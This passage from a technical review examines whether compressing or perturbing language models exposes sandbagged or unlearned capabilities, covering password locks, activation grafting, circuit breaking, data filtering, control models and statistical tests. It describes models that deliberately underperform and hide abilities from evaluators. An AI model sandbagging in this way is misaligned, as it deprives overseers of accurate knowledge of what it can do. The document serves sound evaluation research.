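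How a model was made to sandbag probably matters more. Noise worked much better in Niyigaba and colleagues' tests of models prompted to fail. It raised Qwen3-32B's average score on school science from 18% to 75%, about the same as light fine-tuning. Noise only has to disrupt one instruction in a prompted model, whereas a trained password lock seems harder to disrupt.

### Setting one internal value

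*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* gives more evidence that noise fails on trained locks. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) built password-locked versions of eleven models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Noise recovered 0% to 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. Their method, grafting, recovered 94% to 101%, about as much as fine-tuning.

Grafting changes a model's internal activity while it runs. At a given layer, the researchers subtract the average activity of the sandbagging model from that of the honest model, which gives a direction v of length one. They then replace the activity h with

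h − (hᵀv)v + t·v

The middle term removes the activity's value along v, and the last term replaces it with t, the average when the model is honest. This edit is applied in up to five layers, chosen to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to its honest ones.

In one small Qwen model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the researchers raised it, accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then rose sharply. Setting it to zero recovered only about a quarter to a third of the gap. If trained locks generally work like this, small disturbances may show no effect even when they push the model in the right direction, and the evaluator would have no sign that a larger push would work.

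The choice of layers also mattered. In a locked Llama-3-8B, grafting the best five layers recovered 100% of the gap, while grafting about 23 layers recovered only 45%. The larger graft seems to have disrupted the model's ordinary processing, so even a precisely aimed change can damage the skill it is meant to reveal.

### What grafting needs to know

To use grafting, an evaluator needs access to the model's internal activity and a few examples of it behaving honestly. Two pairs of honest and sandbagging responses recovered 97% of the gap, and five recovered all of it. In the password-locked models, though, the honest examples came from running the model with its password, and an evaluator who has the password can measure the hidden ability directly.

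Le and colleagues found that a direction calculated from school science questions also unlocked hazardous biology, so the examples don't have to cover the dangerous subject. But the direction has to come from the same kind of sandbagging. One taken from a model prompted to fail recovered about 0% of the gap in a model trained to fail. When the researchers looked for the direction without the password, using correct answers to safe questions, they recovered only about 28% of the gap.

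In most of these tests, the model chose an answer letter. On programming tasks, grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models specialized for code, but only 39% in a general model, whose unlocked performance also fell by 22 points. Grafting did even worse on some models that had learned to sandbag in free-form writing through reinforcement learning (training by reward). In three of four cases, no graft restored the ability without making the writing less fluent. Le and colleagues think the suppression was spread over many generated tokens rather than concentrated where the model chose an answer.

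### Suppression that acts again at each layer

Grafting also failed on a model that combined a password lock with circuit breaking, a safety method that trains a model to redirect its internal activity on unwanted content. The model's accuracy with the password was within 4 points of the original's, so the ability was intact. But without the password, grafting lowered the score slightly, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap.

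Le and colleagues built a correction that closely reproduced the unlocked model's internal activity, but it recovered almost none of the hidden skill. They infer that later layers redirected the activity again after each correction. To reveal the skill, noise or rounding might have to disable several of these layers at once without destroying the skill itself, though Le and colleagues didn't test this with compression.

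Niyigaba and colleagues similarly found that adding noise to two circuit-broken Mistral models left accuracy at or near zero. Fine-tuning still raised the base model's accuracy to between 55% and 58%, but it raised the instruction-tuned model's to only 29% to 34%, not far above guessing.

Scoring can hide this kind of failure. Le and colleagues grafted a circuit-broken model released by another team, and it appeared to recover 89% of the gap when scored only on which answer letter it preferred. But much of the text it wrote was incoherent, and its coherent answers recovered only 35%.

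### Models that never learned the material

Compressing some models reveals no hidden knowledge of a subject because they never learned it. Researchers can create such a model by removing text on the subject from the training data before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, training several models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models kept their unrelated abilities.

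They then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. In Che and colleagues' tests, by contrast, 16 steps undid the unlearning. A little training on related text can bring back knowledge that is merely suppressed, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge has to learn it.

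The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. So filtering reduces what a model can recall unaided, but a user who supplies the right documents may still get help. A filter can also miss relevant text, and a more capable model might infer some of the removed information from ordinary science.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent either, since developers also design unlearning methods to resist retraining. Eventual success doesn't prove that the knowledge was hidden, since the never-taught model in Jain and colleagues' plot-twist experiment had caught up by 3,000 steps. Early retraining results are more informative, especially on facts that the retraining text doesn't contain. A compression test could show no recovery in both a filtered model and a robustly suppressed one, but retraining on separate facts might restore the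 answers only in the suppressed model.

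## Controls that make a result interpretable

A score that rises or stays low after compression has several possible explanations, and a good test design rules them out one at a time. Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget a hazardous subject, the model now does badly on questions about it, and an evaluator wants to know whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Compressing the comparison models

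The evaluator should apply the same compression to the original model, from before the safety training, and to a model that was never taught the capability. Compression may raise a model's score by making it guess more often or write answers in a form that the scoring program accepts more readily, in which case the never-taught model's score should rise too. If the original model's score collapses, compression has destroyed the knowledge, so a low score from the model under test doesn't show that it had no hidden capability.

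The evaluator should run the uncompressed and compressed models with the same software, hardware and prompt template. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 25,000 questions, then ran it again under four conditions: with the same command, in different software, on one chip instead of eight, and on an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong, because tiny rounding errors add up differently each time.

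With all three compressed models scored, the evaluator can calculate how much of the missing knowledge came back:

recovered share = (U − N) / (O − N)

U is the score of the compressed model under test, N the score of the compressed never-taught model, and O the score of the compressed original. A share of 0% means the model under test does no better than one that never learned the material, and 100% means it does as well as the original.

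### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues published all the scores needed for this calculation. The table gives the scores of the model they trained to forget with gradient ascent and a retain set, measured on the facts it was meant to forget.

| | News, full precision | News, 4 bits | Books, full precision | Books, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Unlearned | 28.9 | 50.1 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
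| Never taught | 33.1 | 36.0 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Recovered share | −14% | 77% | −85% | 76% |

For the news articles, the share after rounding is

(50.1 − 36.0) / (54.4 − 36.0) = 14.1 / 18.4 = 77%

and for the books it is

(33.7 − 24.1) / (36.8 − 24.1) = 9.6 / 12.7 = 76%

The shares at full precision are negative because the unlearned model did worse than the never-taught one.

The comparison also shows that repairing a general ability to answer questions can't fully explain this model's score after rounding. Rounding may have repaired that ability, since it improved the model's answers about the news it was meant to retain. But a model with that ability and no knowledge of the forgotten articles should score about 36, as the rounded never-taught model did, and this model scored 14 points higher.

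The share depends on what the evaluator measures. Calculated from the copying scores, it is 41% for the news and 6% for the books. It should also be compared with its value before rounding. A news model unlearned with NPO and a retain set went from 42% before rounding to 84% after, so rounding restored only part of the knowledge it showed.

These percentages are less precise than they look. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports that the score for forgotten news facts is based on 100 questions. *MUSE*, by the benchmark's developers Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), gives a 95% confidence interval of 26.8 to 39.5 for the never-taught news model at full precision. If the rounded models' scores are about as uncertain, the 14-point gap on news is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 9.6-point gap on books is borderline. The recovered share is even less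 certain, because it is one uncertain difference divided by another. A rough calculation that treats the three scores as independent puts the recovered share for news anywhere from about 30% to over 100%. The models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question analysis would probably narrow that range.

The share also does not describe an unlearning method in general. Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both unlearned the books by gradient ascent with a retain set, but they tuned the training differently. Lee and colleagues' model scored 10.7 on retained facts, and Zhang and colleagues' model scored 44.2. An evaluator who wants to judge the method has to repeat the unlearning several times and compress each result.

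### When no never-taught model exists

MUSE could include never-taught models because it added the knowledge itself. Meta released Llama 2 before the BBC published the articles, and the base model used for the novels had not been pretrained on them. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so making a never-taught model means pretraining again without it, which usually costs too much. O'Brien and colleagues did pretrain models on filtered data, but this is rare, so most evaluators will have no never-taught model.

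In their test on famous people, Zhang and colleagues report no score for a model that had never read about these people, or for the rounded original. The rounded gradient-ascent model scored 49.3, and the full-precision original scored 76.4. With the full-precision original in place of the rounded one, the recovered share is about 59% if a never-taught model would score 10, and 26% if it would score 40.

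As a partial control, an evaluator can add questions that the model cannot know the answers to, such as questions about invented people or events after its training. If compression raises the score on these from 5% to 9%, about four points of any rise on the real questions probably come from guessing or scoring. The control questions need to match the real ones in style and difficulty. Even then, they can't show how far a model could get by reasoning from related knowledge.

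Another useful comparison is a subject that the model is weak on but nobody tried to suppress, perhaps medieval Icelandic law. If compression raises the score on that subject just as much, the rise on the hazardous subject is poor evidence of suppression. A separate model that never learned the hazardous subject well can also help, though it may respond to compression differently, so several would be better than one.

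These substitutes support only a much weaker conclusion. The strength of the evidence depends on how often models never taught the capability show the same rise, and without such models the evaluator doesn't know that rate. A rise then justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that the model has the capability.

### Several strengths and methods

Testing a single compressed copy can be misleading because mild compression may leave the suppression in place, strong compression may destroy the knowledge, and the useful range differs between models. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) rounded two small Qwen3 models to different precisions and gave them 8,398 multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 25%.

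| Precision | Accuracy, 0.6 billion weights | Accuracy, 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| 6 bits | 49.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 bits | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| 4 bits, groups of 32 weights | 39.6% | 60.8% |
| 4 bits, groups of 128 weights | 36.8% | not tested |
| 3 bits | 24.6% | not tested |

At 3 bits, the smaller model had no capability left for a compression test to reveal. At 4 bits with the larger groups, it had lost about half its margin over guessing. The two 4-bit rows show that the number of bits doesn't fully describe the damage, so the evaluator should measure the damage directly, on ordinary questions of the same kind as those used to test for hidden capabilities.

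If compression breaks the suppression before it destroys the knowledge, the score should rise as compression gets stronger and then fall. A peak at one setting, with no rise at the settings on either side, is more likely to be luck. It could still be real if the useful range is narrow, and the evaluator can check this by testing the same compressed copy on new questions.

Testing both rounding and pruning helps rule out a quirk of one format or program. If the knowledge returns under both, a faulty file or mismatched template is an unlikely explanation.

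### Random noise of equal size

Rounding gives only one result, so the evaluator can also add random noise the size of the rounding error to the unrounded weights many times and see how often the score rises. Doing the same to the never-taught model shows the range of gains that occur without hidden knowledge. If 20 noisy copies of the never-taught model gain at most 4 points, a 20-point gain in the model under test is hard to dismiss as chance.

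But noise of the same size can do different amounts of damage. Khan and T added noise to the smaller Qwen3 model with the same average error as 4-bit rounding. Across five noisy copies, between 45% and 68% of the model's answers changed, compared with 51% in the rounded copy. It is therefore better to match the noise to the rounding by its effect on the model's ordinary behaviour than by the size of the changes to the weights.

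One suitable measure is total variation, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token:

TV = ½ · Σ |p − q|

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the compressed copy gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The total variation is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) averaged this measure over many positions in a text for 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. When the average was 0.1, the copy's first choice of token differed from the original's at roughly 10% of positions, whatever the type of damage. This rule was less accurate on code for two of the models. KL divergence, a more common measure, was harder to interpret because the same value could correspond to very different numbers of changed choices, depending on the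 model and text.

Felicio also compared how far each type of damage moved the gap between a model's two leading tokens. With the overall effect held equal, standard compression methods moved it 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as random noise did, so noise seems a fair stand-in for compression when testing ordinary behaviour. Felicio did not study suppressed knowledge, where the two may well differ because only rounding can cancel a small unlearning update.

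### A model with a known lock

When compression reveals nothing, the evaluator needs to know whether it would have revealed a hidden capability if one existed. The best check is to compress a model with a known hidden capability. The evaluator can make one by training a copy of the original model to fail on a harmless subject unless the prompt contains a password. If the compressed copy still fails without the password, the test is too weak to support any conclusion about the model under test.

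Researchers need to confirm that a locked model is hiding a capability that the password can restore. Taylor and colleagues required the 10-point gain from the password to be statistically significant on 100 questions. They also required their honest models to score within 5 points of the models they started from, so that accidental damage would not be mistaken for a lock.

The suppression in the control model should resemble the kind the evaluator suspects, since noise that overcomes a prompt instruction to underperform often fails when the underperformance was trained in. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging models were harder to detect when they had learned to imitate a real weaker model's answers than when they had learned from instructions to underperform. They warn that even password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

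Trying the test on a handful of locked models gives only a rough estimate of its sensitivity. If compression unlocks ten models out of ten, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%, because at that rate it would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If the rate is 74%, 5% of models that were never taught the skill show a rise, and the evaluator starts with a 50% chance of a hidden skill, then seeing no rise lowers that chance to about 21%. This is below the 33% in the first section's example, but still too high to call the model safe if the skill is dangerous.

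### Scoring the answers and choosing the settings

The score should count correct content, and on multiple-choice tests only the part above chance. One way to correct for guessing is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (100% − chance)

so 40% on a four-option test becomes 15/75, or 20%. For written answers, a grader should check the facts without knowing which model wrote them, and should record refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answers separately. This prevents a fall in refusals, or a change in formatting, from passing for knowledge.

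Reporting the best score from many settings inflates the result, as it did with the noisy copies in the sandbagging tests. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the setting and reporting its score on the other half.

Khan and T studied whether disagreement between two compressed copies of a model reveals wrong answers. Up to nine copies and five ways of measuring disagreement gave them 45 combinations for the smaller model. They picked the best combination on half the questions and tested it on the other 4,199. Its advantage over the model's own confidence, which requires nothing extra to measure, was too small to distinguish from zero.

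Questions about the same fact should stay in the same half, or the second half will repeat facts from the first. If the evaluator also searches for particular weights to delete, they should run the same search on the never-taught model, because choosing which weights to delete can itself create a skill. Splitting the questions makes each score less precise, so an evaluator with few questions can swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two results.

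The full design takes a lot of computing. It uses four models: the one under test, the original, the never-taught model and one with a known lock. Each has 25 damaged versions (three levels of rounding, two of pruning and 20 noisy copies), so the evaluator has to test 100 in all. With 300 questions, that means 30,000 answers to grade.

### Confirming with another method

A second elicitation method is most useful if it has different weaknesses from compression. Putting solved examples in the prompt should come first, because it takes little effort and sometimes works as well as changing the weights. Fine-tuning is more powerful, but the choice of training examples matters. Taylor and colleagues succeeded by training on one correct answer to the task itself, but not by training on tasks where the model wasn't sandbagging, or by training it not to refuse.

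Because their honest models sometimes improved as well, the evaluator should give the never-taught model the same training. Training on some facts and testing on unrelated ones, as Deeb and Roger did, is better still where the subject allows it. Neither that training nor compression supplies the answers, so if both recover correct facts that the never-taught model doesn't produce, the result is very hard to explain without hidden knowledge. But both can also improve the form of an answer, so higher scores from both are weak evidence unless a grader has checked the content.

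### Comparing answers question by question

A model can keep the same score after compression while giving different answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with six quantization methods and tested them on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. On school maths problems, 12% to 30% of answers switched under two of the methods.

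Dutta and colleagues explain that the gains and losses balance because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so compression changes those more often. This offsets the fact that a right answer can go wrong in several ways, while a wrong one has only one way to become right. On the MMLU exam questions, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2's first choice was more probable than its second by 0.76 when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. Compressing the model with one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

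So compression will make almost any model answer some new questions correctly. An evaluator who collects only these gains could find "hidden knowledge" in a model that was hiding nothing. The losses have to count too, as in this invented test of 200 questions:

| | Right after compression | Wrong after compression |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before compression** | 60 | 8 |
| **Wrong before compression** | 22 | 110 |

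The score rises from 68 to 82 correct answers, or from 34% to 41%. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, ignores the 170 questions on which compression made no difference. If compression had no overall effect, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 22 or more gains is 0.8%, so luck is a poor explanation. McNemar's original statistic is

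(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = (22 − 8)² / 30 = 6.5

which is well above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84. A test that treated the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions would put the chance of such a rise at about 7%, and the evaluator might have dismissed it.

Kübler and colleagues recommend the coin-toss version for checking whether compression has made a model worse, and with enough questions they could detect a loss of 0.3 percentage points. The same test works for gains. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as the overlap scores in MUSE, they use a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the original and compressed models' scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

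One of their shortcuts would be harmful in a compression test. To save time, they remove questions whose result is unlikely to change, including those that the uncompressed model got wrong in all ten trial runs. Safety training may be hiding the model's ability to answer these questions.

McNemar's test can show that a rise is probably real, but not what caused it, so the never-taught model is still necessary. Suppose that model gains 12 answers and loses 10, for a net gain of 2, compared with 14 for the model being tested. If the two models' changes are independent, a difference of 12 or more would arise by chance about 5% of the time. This is much weaker evidence than the earlier 0.8%, and the evaluator would want more questions before drawing a conclusion.

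### From pattern to conclusion

None of these steps rules out the possibility that someone deliberately trained the model to show a behaviour only after compression, a risk that Kadadekar notes. A behaviour that appears after compression may therefore not be one that safety training suppressed. The table applies when the evaluator has scored content above chance and reports results on questions that were not used to choose the settings.

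| Observed pattern | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model under test rises well above the never-taught model, and a second method agrees | The capability was very probably in the weights. The recovered share estimates how much this compression exposed, and more may remain hidden. |
| The model under test and the never-taught model rise by similar amounts | The rise is no evidence of a hidden capability. |
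| The model under test rises, but no never-taught model exists | A hidden capability is possible. The evaluator should try substitute comparisons and a second method. |
| The score rises at one setting and falls back on new questions | The rise was probably luck. |
| Rounding restores the capability, but equally damaging noise does not | The capability was present, and rounding probably cancelled a small update. |
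| Refusals fall, but correct answers do not increase | The model's propensity changed. Its capability remains unknown. |
| The score stays low, and the compressed original falls to the never-taught model's level | Compression destroyed the capability, so the test shows nothing. |
| The score stays low, the original holds up, and the known lock stays shut | The test cannot detect this kind of suppression. |
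| The score stays low, the original holds up, and the known lock opens | Suppression similar to the lock is less likely. Stronger or different suppression remains possible. |
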